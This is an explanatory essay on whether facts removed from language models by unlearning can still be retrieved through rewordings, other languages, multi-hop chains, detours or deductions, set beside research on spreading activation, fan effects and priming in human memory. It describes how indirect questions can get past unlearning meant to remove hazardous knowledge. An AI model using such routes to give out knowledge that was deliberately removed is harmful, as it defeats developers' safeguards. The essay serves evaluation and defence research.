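# Can harmful knowledge in language models be reached through indirect associative paths?

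## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous collections of text, and the models can then answer questions about much of it. Some of that knowledge is unwelcome, such as a private person's address, long passages of a copyrighted novel, or help with making a biological weapon. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove such knowledge from a trained model without building a new one from scratch. Researchers usually check the result by asking directly for the removed fact, and they count a wrong answer or a refusal as success. In people, failing to recall a fact when asked directly is weak evidence that the memory is gone. Someone who cannot recall a book's author from its title may still remember the author from the name of the author's wife, or by thinking through the author's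 other books. The question is whether language models are similar, so that a fact they no longer give when asked directly can still be reached through related facts, and whether this matters for knowledge that could do harm.

The harms in question are mostly biological, chemical and cyber. Some training data contributes disproportionately to dangerous capabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*; for instance, a model trained on virology papers may be better at assisting with harmful biology. A company that runs a model on its own servers can put filters between the model and the user, but once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone who downloads them can switch the filters off. Further training can often undo the remaining protections cheaply, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*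 (2026) notes. Developers may therefore want a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, which they can try to achieve through unlearning or by leaving dangerous text out of the training data. An international research agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describes unlearning as useful but fragile, because even the versions designed to resist tampering withstand only several hundred steps of training aimed at undoing them. Few researchers experiment on hazardous knowledge itself, and nearly all the tests of indirect questions use celebrities, invented people and novels as stand-ins.

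### A model made to forget who wrote *The Shining*

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop producing the fact that Stephen King wrote the horror novel *The Shining*, an example from *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2026). After unlearning, the model fails to answer "Who wrote *The Shining*?", so the unlearning passes the usual check. But the model may still answer "Stephen King" when asked who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance.

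Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (*The Shining*, author, Stephen King). In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) count a model as having a fact if it produces the right object when given the subject and relation. If we treat this as retrieval, *The Shining* is the cue, the name or description in the question from which retrieval starts, and Stephen King is the content, the answer it should reach. A link is the stored association that leads from the cue to the content, and a hop is one step along a link. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" takes the direct route, a single hop from the usual cue. An indirect route is any other way to reach the same content.

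The Jack Torrance question needs two hops, from Torrance to the novel and from the novel to King. The novel is the bridge entity, the unstated item that links the cue to the answer. Test writers have to take care not to name it in the question. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instruct a language model to write a question about the continent of Louis Joseph's country of citizenship without mentioning France, because that would reveal the bridge entity.

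### What a language model stores

A language model, which contains no list of triples, takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word breaks into several. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which many of the experiments use, has 32 layers.

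Each layer changes the representations in two steps. First, attention moves information between positions in the text. In "The author of *The Shining* is", the representation at "is" can take in what earlier layers computed at "Shining" and "author". Then the MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network) works on each position separately, combining the numbers there with large tables of learned numbers. Researchers studying factual recall often look for stored associations in these blocks. After the last layer, an output stage converts the representation at the final position into probabilities for the next token, and an ordinary model gives "Stephen" a high probability. This whole design is called a transformer.

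A "link" is shorthand for the model's tendency to make certain content probable when given a certain cue. Everything the model learned is stored in its weights, so this tendency may be spread over a great many of them, and the same weights serve many other links. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) contrast this with a database, in which one can find an entry and delete it. Nobody can cleanly locate and delete a single item in a model's weights. Keeping the item out of the training data doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce it either, because models generalize. Bogen and colleagues note that a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like Spiderman.

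### What unlearning sets out to do

An unlearning method uses a forget set of what the model should lose and a retain set of what it should keep. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the word "unlearning" for a strict standard of success. The changed model should be approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on $D \setminus F$, the training data $D$ without the forget set $F$.

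That standard is nearly unusable for *The Shining*. $F$ would have to contain every page that reveals who wrote the book, and retraining a large model just for comparison is usually infeasible. Most work on facts therefore defines unlearning more loosely, as changing a trained model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge.

It can be unclear exactly what a model should forget. Yoon and colleagues observe that "forget Stephen King" could refer to his biography, his books, quotations from them or talk about the film adaptations. In Shah and colleagues' running example, the forget set contains the facts that King wrote *The Shining* and that his spouse is Tabitha King. Some facts the model should keep are easy to separate from these, such as who wrote *1984*, but others are harder. Shah and colleagues want the model to keep the fact that Jack Torrance is the protagonist of *The Shining*,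 which is about the novel but is also the first hop of the question that brought King's name back. A careful method preserves facts closely related to the removed one, and indirect routes run through those related facts.

A careless unlearning method can also suppress too much. In *FAITHUN*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) test whether a model has forgotten that Tom Cruise is a citizen of the United States. A method can pass that test by making the model unlikely to answer "U.S.A." to any question, so they also ask about Andy Warhol's citizenship, which the model should still get right.

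A method that passes both tests may have either suppressed the knowledge or erased it. Suppression blocks the output of knowledge that the weights still hold, while erasure removes the stored knowledge. The model's output on the direct question doesn't show which has happened, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. How much of the answer an observer can read from the output depends on the output stage, but how much of it the internal representations carry depends on the earlier layers. Training can make the output stage insensitive to the answer while leaving those layers unchanged. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also describes an intermediate level, attenuation, at which the knowledge is weaker inside the model but may still be partly recoverable.

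*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes erased from concealed knowledge differently. It counts knowledge as erased if no prompt brings it back, even if a little further training would. By that criterion, common unlearning methods do erase knowledge. The definition is sensible for a model that outsiders can reach only through prompts. It is less useful for studying indirect questions, because an indirect question is itself a prompt. If an indirect question retrieves the knowledge, the criterion classes that knowledge as concealed, whether the model used the old link or a different path.

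### Five kinds of indirect question

To tell those two cases apart, one has to look at what a question does with the removed link. There are five possibilities.

1. *A rewording.* The question relies on the same link under another phrasing, another name or another language. A model that no longer produces "Stephen King" may still produce "Stephen Edwin King".
2. *A chain that ends in the removed link.* Jack Torrance leads to *The Shining*, and *The Shining* leads to King.
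3. *A chain that begins with the removed link.* The developer removes Tom Cruise's citizenship and then asks for the continent of his country. Cruise leads to the United States, and the United States to North America.
4. *A detour.* The question reaches the content from a cue whose link is still in place: "Which novelist is married to Tabitha King?"
5. *A deduction.* Facts that the model kept jointly imply the one it lost. Suppose it still has the fact that *The Shining* was the third published novel by the author of *Carrie*, and the fact that King wrote *Carrie*. The authorship of *The Shining* follows.

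If a model won't answer a question but answers a reworded version, that is the clearest sign of suppression, because only the wording has changed. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls this "superficial forgetting", in which the model stops giving one phrasing of an answer but still gives others with the same meaning. Switching languages can have the same effect as rewording. In tests on three models, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that forgetting often carried over between closely related languages but could weaken sharply across more distant ones and across scripts. It could also carry over better in one direction than in the other.

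The two sorts of chain are easy to misread. When a model fails the direct question and passes the Jack Torrance question, it is tempting to conclude that the model found a way around the cut. But this chain runs straight through the cut. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give the reason in a formula. They assign each fact $t$ a confidence $u(t)$, an estimate of how firmly the model holds it, and define the confidence of a path $P$ as

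$$C(P) = \min_{t \in P} u(t),$$

so that a path is as strong as its weakest fact. If unlearning had really brought the link from *The Shining* to King down to nothing, the Torrance path would be worth nothing too, however well the model remembers Torrance. The same goes for Tom Cruise's continent.

So a right answer to either sort of chain needs another explanation. The link may never have gone away, and unlearning only blocked its use from the usual cue. Or the model has a shortcut, a direct association between the first cue and the final answer that makes the bridge unnecessary. Plenty of web pages mention Jack Torrance and Stephen King together, and a model could easily have picked up a link between the two. Or the model guessed. King is a good guess for the author of almost any famous horror novel, and the template that Yang and colleagues use for testing offers three answers to choose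 from, so that a blind guess is right about a third of the time. (Even a sound answer to the continent question gives away less than the removed fact did, since North America contains many countries.)

The first explanation is often the likely one. Choi and colleagues remove single facts, such as who runs Tesla, and then ask questions that depend on them, such as where Tesla's chief executive was born. They conclude that unlearning works on the single facts but doesn't extend to the questions that depend on them. Yet when they used methods that left Llama 3.1 in working order, the model still ranked the right answer first on about two thirds of the direct questions. Unlearning had removed little of those facts, so the indirect questions had little removal to get around.

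Detours are different because they never use the removed link. A model could lose every trace of the association between *The Shining* and King and still name Tabitha King's husband. That answer is correct behaviour if the developer wanted to remove only the fact that King wrote the book. But if the developer wanted to remove King entirely, or if the content is dangerous whatever cue leads to it, the detour is a leak, and removing the original link more thoroughly would not stop it.

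With deductions the removed fact itself comes back. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, work with an invented family in which Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. A model can lose that fact and keep two others, that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. Their definition of thorough removal takes in every such route at once. Let $K$ be the facts the model had, $U$ the facts that unlearning removed, $R$ a set of rules (a husband's child is the wife's child, and so on) and $\Omega$ everything that follows from a set of facts under the rules. The model has "deeply" unlearned a fact $k$ only if

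$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

Real families make the rule about husbands and wives unreliable, which is one reason to test it on an invented one.

Only detours and deductions can show that other routes stayed open after a link was removed, and deductions show it only if separate evidence establishes that the link was removed and not just suppressed. A model with a suppressed link could still use it to answer the *Carrie* question, without deducing anything. So the logical form of a question is a poor guide to what a right answer proves. Qian and colleagues sort indirect questions into six forms, including chains, aliases and elimination of alternatives, which is useful for finding out which forms get past an unlearning method. But a chain can end in the removed link, begin with it or avoid it altogether, and a right answer means something different in each case.

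It also matters whether the model or the user makes the deduction. The model may combine the two facts internally, which is known as latent recall, or it may write out the intermediate steps. Alternatively, the user may ask two innocent questions and put the answers together. Wu and colleagues have this last case in mind, since their definition depends only on whether the premises are still in the model. A developer worried about misuse would count all three as leaks, but the last requires no association inside the model between the premises and the conclusion.

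## How spreading activation works, and the fan effect in people and models

An indirect question can retrieve content only if something connects its cue to that content. Psychologists explain such connections in human memory with the theory of spreading activation, in which memory is a network of linked items. Thinking of one item activates it, and some of the activation spreads along the links to neighbouring items, making them easier to retrieve.

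### From a dictionary program to a theory of memory

The theory of spreading activation started as a computer program for comparing the meanings of two English words, which Quillian (1966) described in *Semantic Memory*. He encoded dictionary definitions by hand as nodes and labelled links, then joined them into one network, so that the word "food" in the definition of "plant" led to the definition of "food". Given two words, the program searched outward from each in turn, tagging every node it reached with the starting word and the previous node. When it reached a node already tagged with the other word, the two searches had met, and the program used the tags to trace the path back to both words. The searches from "cry" and "comfort" met at "sad", because to cry is to make a sad sound and to comfort can be to make something less sad.

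The program found two paths between "plant" and "live". The direct path stayed inside the definition of "plant", which describes a live structure. The indirect path crossed into the definition of "food". A plant gets food from the air, and food is something a being has to take in to keep alive. Quillian calls the first kind of result retrieval and the second inference, because nobody had entered the second statement into the machine. He thought the most important property of his network was that it could answer questions nobody had anticipated when storing the information. The same property makes it harder for a developer to remove a fact.

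Quillian's tags were all or nothing, so once the search had found a remote connection, it counted as much as a close one. Collins and Loftus (1975), in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing*, describe Quillian's theory as a design for building human-like memory into a computer. They adapted it to people, adding assumptions so that it could explain experimental results. One assumption was that links differ in length. Longer links join less closely related concepts, as Langston's lecture notes, *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 8*, explain, and activation weakens as it travels outward. The theory could then address findings such as the typicality effect, in which people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is. It also offered an explanation of priming, the easier processing of an item after a related one, though compound-cue theory later provided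 a rival explanation.

Anderson (1983), in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory*, also proposes that each concept can send out only so much activation, so the more links lead away from it, the less travels down each one. The number of facts linked to a cue is called its fan. A person recognizes a fact when the combined activation reaching it from the cues in the question passes a threshold, which takes longer when less activation arrives. The theory therefore predicts how long recognition takes as well as whether it succeeds.

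Activation can divide unequally among a concept's links. In one experiment, volunteers studied two facts about a lawyer and four about a farmer. In each session block, they studied both lawyer facts and one farmer fact three times each, and the other farmer facts once each. The farmer's larger fan made little or no difference to how fast people recognized a fact they had studied three times, which took up half of the study time for its cue in both cases. Anderson concluded that activation divides among links according to their relative strength. In an ordinary fan experiment, people study all the facts equally often, so each of $N$ facts gets a share of $1/N$.

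### The equations of ACT-R

Anderson and his colleagues later built these ideas into ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), a general computer model of human thinking. It gives every stored fact $i$ an activation

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}.$$

The base level $B_i$ is how available the fact is whatever the question, and it rises when a person has used the fact often or recently. The sum runs over the cues $j$ in the question. $W_j$ is the share of attention that cue $j$ gets, and $S_{ji}$ is the strength of the association from that cue to the fact. This strength falls as the cue's fan grows:

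$$S_{ji} = S - \ln(\text{fan}_j).$$

Here $S$ is the strength for a cue with only one fact. Because of the logarithm, each additional fact does less damage than the one before it. Going from one fact to two lowers the strength by 0.69, and going from two to three lowers it by another 0.41. Activation then determines how long retrieval takes,

$$\text{retrieval time} = F e^{-A_i},$$

where $F$ converts activation into seconds.

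In the sentence "A doctor is in the bank", the two cues are doctor and bank. For this example, $S = 2$, each cue has a weight of 0.5, the base level is 0 and $F$ is 1 second. If a person knows one fact about the doctor and one about the bank, both associations have strength 2. The activation is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2.0$, and retrieval takes $e^{-2.0}$, or about 0.14 seconds. If the person knows three facts about each, both associations fall to $2 - \ln 3 = 0.90$. The activation is then also 0.90, and retrieval takes about 0.41 seconds, three times as long. With two equally weighted cues, retrieval time grows with the square root of the product of their fans.

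The sum in these equations covers only the cues now receiving attention and their direct associations with the fact, so an item two links away contributes nothing. In this version of the theory, a person who has lost the direct link must first retrieve an intermediate item and then use it as a new cue. In Quillian's program and Anderson's 1983 account, activation can spread across several links, so a distant cue can add to a fact's activation within a single retrieval. The corresponding question for language models is whether they are capable of latent recall.

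### What a network predicts when one link is cut

Suppose activation does travel on, and the cue is *The Shining*, which has links to four items: Stephen King, horror fiction, the film version and hotels. Horror fiction and the film are bridges, each with five links of its own, including one to King. The cue starts with an activation of 1. Every item passes on half of its activation, split equally among its outgoing links, and activation stops after two hops.

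The cue sends out 0.5 over four links, so each link carries 0.125. King receives 0.125 directly. Each bridge also receives 0.125 and passes on half of it, 0.0625, of which a fifth, 0.0125, goes to King. If the direct link is removed and nothing else changes, the cue's 0.5 is divided among the three remaining links.

| Activation received | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Each bridge, from the cue | 0.125 | 0.167 |
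| King, by the direct link | 0.125 | 0 |
| King, through the two bridges together | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| King, in total | 0.150 | 0.033 |

King keeps 22% of the original activation. In a network of this kind, removing a direct link also strengthens the indirect routes, because the cue divides its activation among fewer links. Here the cue's fan falls from four to three, so the indirect routes carry a third more than before.

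The 22% figure depends on the links being equally strong. If the direct link had held seven tenths of the cue's strength and the other three a tenth each, King would have started with 0.360. The cut would still leave 0.033, or 9% of that. A famous fact with one dominant link would lose a larger share of its activation than an obscure fact whose link is one of many equally strong ones.

Whether 22% is enough depends on the retrieval threshold. At a threshold of 0.10, a person recalls King before the cut but not afterwards. At 0.03, the person recalls King both times, but more slowly after the cut. Researchers have to estimate the threshold from observed successes and failures, which are what is in question here. ACT-R also adds random noise to activation, so a person recalls a fact near the threshold on some attempts and not on others. The theory gives a reason to expect that an indirect route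 could work, but we can't use it to establish in advance that one will.

An indirect question supplies a different cue. If it names the film instead of the novel, the film starts with the full activation of 1 and sends 0.1 directly to King, three times what reaches King from the novel after the cut. At a threshold of 0.08, the question about the novel would fail, but the question about the film would succeed even though the link is gone.

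A question about Jack Torrance does worse at retrieving King if Torrance is linked to King only through the novel. If activation is allowed one more hop, it can go from Torrance to *The Shining* and on through the bridges. But however much activation reaches the novel, King gets only 22% of what the novel would have sent on before the cut. If the question still retrieves King easily, suppression or a shortcut is the more likely explanation.

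Even when enough activation arrives to produce an answer, the answer might be wrong. Suppose another horror novelist is one of the five items linked to horror fiction. Before the cut, that novelist receives 0.0125, a twelfth of what King receives. Afterwards, the novelist receives 0.0167, half of King's 0.033. King still leads, but by much less, so noise could more easily reverse the order. Someone relying on the remaining routes would be more likely to name nobody, and also more likely to name the wrong novelist.

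### The fan effect in people

In 1974 Anderson tested whether facts compete in this way. He used invented facts so that he could control how many involved each person and place. Volunteers memorized 26 sentences such as "A doctor is in the bank" and "A lawyer is in the park". Each person and each place appeared in one to three sentences. The volunteers practised on questions such as "Where are the lawyers?" until their recall was perfect. They then saw sentences one at a time on a screen and pressed a key to say whether they had studied each one. The sentences they had not studied recombined the same people and places, so nobody could reject one by spotting an unfamiliar word.

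The more facts people had learned about either the person or the location, the longer they took to respond. Psychologists call this slowing the fan effect. For true sentences, the average time rose from 1.169 seconds when people had learned one fact about the location to 1.248 seconds when they had learned three. For false sentences, it rose from 1.227 to 1.399 seconds. True sentences took 1.357 seconds when people had learned three facts about both the person and the location. These differences are small compared with the time it takes to read a sentence and press a key, but similar differences appeared in many later experiments with other materials, including drawings of faces.

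The ACT-R example gives differences of about the right size, although its constants were chosen for easy arithmetic. With three facts about the person, increasing the number about the location from one to three added 0.135 seconds in the experiment and adds 0.17 seconds in the example. The theory also fits the finding that the person's fan and the location's fan matter about equally. If people searched from the person alone, the number of facts about the location should make no difference.

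People are slow to reject a sentence they never studied, which is harder to explain because there is nothing in memory for them to find. Anderson proposes that they wait for activation from the cues to meet, and say no if it hasn't met after a certain time. They have to wait longer when the cues have large fans, because activation then takes longer to meet and they would otherwise reject sentences they had studied.

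An experiment by Anderson and a colleague tested this idea and gave some evidence about longer paths. Volunteers learned pairs of sentences that shared a subject, such as "The doctor touched the debutante" and "The doctor amused the lawyer", and pairs that shared nothing. They then judged whether a verb and a noun had come from the same sentence. "Touched" and "lawyer" came from different sentences but were linked through "doctor". People took much longer to reject such combinations, and made more mistakes, than when the two sentences had different subjects. When the verb and noun had come from the same sentence, the shared subject made no difference. This result is better evidence for multi-step spread than the fan effect is, because the verb and the noun have no direct link. It also shows that an indirect path can lead people towards a wrong answer.

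Competition also affects knowledge people had before the experiment. Lewis and Anderson taught volunteers fantasy facts about famous people, such as that Napoleon Bonaparte was from India, and then asked about both the fantasy facts and true ones. Volunteers still knew the true facts about a person, but the more fantasy facts they had learned about that person, the longer they took to confirm the true ones.

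Experts are not generally the slowest people to answer questions about their own subject, although the fan effect alone implies that they should be. Anderson found that people confirmed that Ted Kennedy was a senator in 2.16 seconds and that the less famous Birch Bayh was one in 2.50 seconds, although they presumably knew more about Kennedy. Practice is part of the explanation, since fan effects shrink when people overlearn the material. They also shrink when people can judge whether a statement is consistent with what they know, without retrieving the exact fact. The number of facts about a cue is therefore a poor guide to how hard any one of them is to retrieve, unless we also know how strong each fact is.

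Radvansky and Zacks dispute the explanation. In experiments they published in 1991, the fan effect appeared when one object was in several places but not when several objects were in one place. A network with equal links predicts interference in both cases. Radvansky and colleagues later explained the difference with mental models, which are internal representations of situations. On this account, interference depends on how many separate situations a person has stored. A person can imagine several things in one hotel lobby as a single scene and store one model, but one thing in three different places needs three scenes, which compete at retrieval.

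Anderson and Lynne Reder replied in 1999 that a network can produce the uneven pattern if the weights of its links vary. Radvansky challenged that reply for larger sets of data, and a 2004 experiment by Sohn and colleagues supported it. The reply rescues the theory but also weakens it, because a theory with adjustable weights rules out fewer results. In both accounts, retrieval suffers when stored items compete, but the accounts differ over what the items are. If people do merge related facts into one scene, even human memory is more complicated than a set of separate links that someone could cut one at a time.

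### Fan effects in language models

A transformer runs the same layers for every token, however many facts it has learned about a cue. It therefore has no obvious equivalent of slow retrieval, so researchers have to measure something else. In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) used the probability that a model assigns to particular words.

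One of their experiments copied Anderson's design. The prompt listed 26 facts of the form "The Nurse is in the Studio", with up to three facts per person or place, and then asked the model to complete a sentence saying that a person was either present or absent in a place. The researchers recorded the probabilities of "present" and "absent". To reduce the effect of chance, they created 50 slightly altered copies of each model and took the median.

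Roberts and colleagues ran this test on two models, Mistral and SOLAR. When a person was not in the place and the model correctly leaned towards "absent", both models gave that word a lower probability if the person appeared in more facts. The place's fan had a weaker effect in Mistral and the opposite effect in SOLAR. The researchers compare this to Radvansky and Zacks's finding that an object's fan matters more than a location's. The resemblance to people is partial, because people show the fan effect for both true and false sentences, while neither model showed a significant effect when the person was in the place.

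A second experiment looked for a fan effect that came from the training data. Its prompts listed half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether another member was on the list. Roberts and colleagues used ratings that people gave in the 1970s of how typical each item is of its category as a proxy for how many facts each model had learned about it. An earlier computer model of category learning gave some support for this choice, because it had produced fan effects as a special case of typicality. The more typical an absent item was (a robin rather than a penguin, for example), the less probability Mistral and SOLAR gave to "absent". Four other models (RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama-2 and Llama-3) had no significant correlation, though Llama-3 showed a slight trend in the same direction.

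These results warrant caution for several reasons. SOLAR's developers built it from Mistral, so the two positive results are not independent. Before calculating the correlations, Roberts and colleagues discarded probabilities below cut-offs that they took from the results themselves and that differed between models. They also acknowledge that the effects may be weak compared with the probabilities as a whole. It is therefore unclear whether a fan effect ever makes a model give a wrong answer.

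A later study, *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025), did find wrong answers. Cao and colleagues tested seven effects from research on human memory, mainly on a version of GPT-4. For the fan effect, they put 32 facts about people and locations in the prompt, followed by 64 yes-or-no questions, half about listed facts and half about new pairings of the same people and locations. When every person and location appeared once, GPT-4 answered 99.1% of the questions correctly. When each appeared twice, accuracy fell to 91.5%. Smaller versions of Mistral and Llama showed a similar trend with lower accuracy. The paper describes the result as slower retrieval, but Cao and colleagues measured only accuracy.

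Some other effects looked much less human. People remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, while GPT-4 recognized every studied word regardless of its position. Replacing the people and locations with random strings of letters and digits made little difference to GPT-4, although people find meaningless material harder to remember. Both results make sense if the model looks facts up in the prompt, where the exact words are still available, while a person tested on a memorized list can't look back at it.

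For the same reason, both studies offer only limited evidence about removed knowledge. Both tested models on lists in the prompt, and even in the bird experiment training supplied only the typicality of the items, whereas unlearning concerns facts stored in the model's weights. Competition among items in a prompt could come from attention, which divides a fixed total among the positions in the text, and may not follow the same pattern when the model retrieves a fact it learned in training. All the models also date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model might make no errors on a list of 32 facts.

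Finding a fan effect in a model's weights wouldn't demonstrate an indirect route, because every fact in these experiments is one hop from its cue. If a second fact about the lawyer makes the first harder to retrieve, the two facts compete, but retrieval hasn't passed through one item to reach another. A closer test would adapt the experiment with the doctor, the debutante and the lawyer to check whether a shared subject makes a model more likely to accept a false combination.

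Of the seven effects that Cao and colleagues tested, false memory is the closest to spreading activation. People who study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. The standard explanation is that each word on the list sends some activation to "sleep" until it seems familiar. After studying lists of this kind, GPT-4 wrongly recognized 11.4% of the related words that had been left out, compared with 5.3% of unstudied words in general, while the smaller models almost never accepted one. This is modest evidence that related words can together bring up a word that was not on the list. But "bed" and "dream" are each directly associated with "sleep", so this too takes only one hop.

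## Priming in people and in language models

People recognize the word "tiger" slightly faster after reading "lion" than after reading "radio". Psychologists call this semantic priming and use it to study which items in memory are connected. The kind most relevant to indirect paths is mediated priming, in which two words are related only through a third, unmentioned word. For example, "lion" is related to "stripes" through "tiger".

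### How psychologists measure priming

In a lexical decision task, a person sees a string of letters and presses a key to say whether it is a real word. The string to be judged is the target, and the word that comes before it is the prime. The priming effect is how much faster people respond, on average, after a related prime than after an unrelated one. In 1971 Meyer and Schvaneveldt used the task to show that people recognize "butter" as a word faster when it is paired with "bread" than with an unrelated word. The task doesn't require thinking about what "butter" means, so the result suggested that reading a word automatically makes related words more accessible. Some later experiments used naming instead, in which the person reads the target aloud.

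Ordinary priming is weak evidence that activation travels along links, because it has other explanations. Cats and dogs both have fur and claws, so if the mind represents each word as a pattern of features, reading "dog" activates part of the pattern for "cat" without any link between them. A language model's representations resemble such patterns more than they resemble a network of links. People also use strategies. They may guess which word is coming, or check after reading the target whether it fits the prime, since a string that fits must be a word. Neither explanation works well for "lion" and "stripes", which share few features and don't seem related at first glance.

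### Priming through an unmentioned word

De Groot made the first attempt to find mediated priming in seven lexical decision experiments, published in 1983. She used pairs such as "bull" and "milk", which are related through "cow". She found priming for directly related pairs but not for mediated ones, and concluded that activation doesn't travel across more than one link. However, she had compared the mediated primes with a neutral prime, the word "blank", which other psychologists argued was a poor baseline because it was repeated so often. Compared with unrelated primes, the mediated primes in her first four experiments sped up responses by 18 to 35 milliseconds.

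Balota and Lorch reported in 1986 that "lion" primed "stripes" when people read the target aloud, but they too found no reliable effect in lexical decision. One explanation was that people look back at the prime when deciding whether the target is a word. If they lean towards answering "not a word" when the two seem unrelated, they respond more slowly to "stripes" after "lion", which hides any benefit from spreading activation.

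McNamara and Altarriba (1988), in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*, tested that explanation in two ways. They first removed the directly related pairs from the list, so that looking back would no longer help. Mediated priming was then 21 milliseconds, compared with 2 milliseconds when the list included direct pairs. In a second experiment, people had to judge every string, including the primes, which made it less obvious that the words came in pairs. Mediated priming appeared again, even with direct pairs in the list. Further experiments showed that it was smaller than direct priming and also occurred with new sets of words.

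Livesay and Burgess (1998), in *Mediated Priming does not Rely on Weak Semantic Relatedness or Local Co-occurrence*, repeated the naming experiment with 45 students and Balota and Lorch's 48 sets of words. McNamara had tried a longer chain in 1992, from "mane" through "lion" and "tiger" to "stripes". The table gives the priming effects in milliseconds, relative to unrelated primes.

| Experiment | Task | Direct pairs | Mediated pairs |
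|---|---|---|---|
| Balota and Lorch | Naming | 26 | 17 |
| Balota and Lorch | Lexical decision | 47 | 7 |
| McNamara and Altarriba | Lexical decision on every string | 24 | 10 |
| Livesay and Burgess | Naming | 23 | 9 |
| McNamara | Lexical decision on every string | not reported here | 10 (three links) |

These effects are small. The students in Livesay and Burgess's experiment took 598 milliseconds to start saying a target after an unrelated prime and 589 after a mediated one. Priming also measures something easier than recall, because the experimenter puts "stripes" on the screen and the person only has to recognize it. A little activation could speed up recognition and still be far too weak to bring "stripes" to mind unprompted. Similarly, traces of a fact removed from a language model could make the right answer slightly more probable without the model ever producing it.

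### Could weak direct links explain it?

Ratcliff and McKoon proposed the compound-cue theory, which explains priming without spreading activation. The reader combines the prime and the target in short-term memory into a single cue. The more familiar the combination is, the faster the reader decides that the target is a word. On this account, priming is never mediated. "Lion" primes "stripes" because the two have a weak direct association, which doesn't show up in surveys where people give the first word that comes to mind.

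McKoon and Ratcliff supported this in 1992 with pairs such as "deer" and "grain", which they considered slightly related, although the surveys didn't connect them directly or through a third word. These pairs produced as much priming as the mediated pairs did. In another experiment, "hospital" primed "baby", a word it often appears with in text, while "room", which appears with "baby" less often, did not. The results show that a weak direct association can be enough for priming, but not that such associations cause the priming in pairs like "lion" and "stripes".

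If direct associations were responsible, the mediated pairs with stronger direct associations should show more priming. Balota and Lorch asked people to rate how closely each pair was associated, and the ratings had almost no correlation with the size of the effect ($r = -0.017$). McNamara separated the pairs that might plausibly be directly related from those that weren't, and found an effect of 8 milliseconds for the first group and 10 for the second. Livesay and Burgess counted how often the two words of each pair occurred within ten words of each other in about 131 million words of text, and that count didn't predict priming either.

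None of these comparisons is decisive. With only 48 pairs and effects of a few milliseconds, noise could easily hide a real correlation. Livesay and Burgess also used a computer model to measure how far apart the words were in meaning, based on the contexts in which they appear. Mediated pairs that were further apart showed more priming, the opposite of what the compound-cue theory predicts. But the model also placed mediated pairs further apart than unrelated ones, so it may be a poor measure of weak associations.

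Livesay and Burgess also found that only about half of the mediated pairs produced any priming, which is hard to explain by simple spreading activation. "Bat" and "bounce", which share the context of a ball, belonged to a group with a priming effect of 16 milliseconds. "Day" and "dark" belonged to a group that showed no effect, although "day" is obviously linked to "night" and "night" to "dark". Livesay and Burgess conclude that the two words need a history of shared contexts and that a chain of strong links is not enough. If facts in a language model behaved the same way, a developer couldn't tell which indirect routes would work just by checking which links were still in place.

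The cleanest way to rule out old associations is to use nonsense words, as Hayes and Bissett did in 1998. They taught volunteers that one nonsense word went with a second, and later that the first also went with a third. In a lexical decision task afterwards, the second and third words primed each other, although the volunteers had never studied them as a pair. However, the volunteers might have thought of the second word while learning the third, and so formed a direct link between the two during the experiment.

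Researchers also disagree about what priming changes. *Spreading activation* theories place the effect in memory, whereas others place it in the decision about the target. In *A double prime test of spreading activation in semantic priming*, 94 participants saw two primes and then a target, and had to choose which of two similar words, such as "war" and "wax", the target had been. In one condition the primes were "soldier" and "candle", so one was related to the right answer and the other to the wrong one. This gave no advantage over two unrelated primes in any of four experiments. The researchers conclude that primes bias decisions without activating the target in memory. However, the result is weaker evidence against spreading activation than it seems, because the second related prime should have activated the wrong answer too, which could have cancelled the benefit.

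The evidence favours some form of mediation in people. Mediated priming also appears in naming tasks, which don't require people to decide whether the target is a word. But the experiments don't establish that activation passes through "tiger" to reach "stripes", and shared contexts might explain the results instead.

### How far priming reaches, and in which direction

McNamara's "mane" experiment found priming across three links. To study longer distances, researchers build a network from word associations, joining each word to the words that people give in response to it. The path length between two words is the smallest number of links connecting them. In 2017, Kenett and colleagues proposed path length as a measure of distance in meaning, and their group built such networks for Hebrew. In 2020, Kumar, Balota and Steyvers used a network of 5,018 English words. In both cases, path length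 was related to how quickly people responded to pairs of words, as spreading activation predicts.

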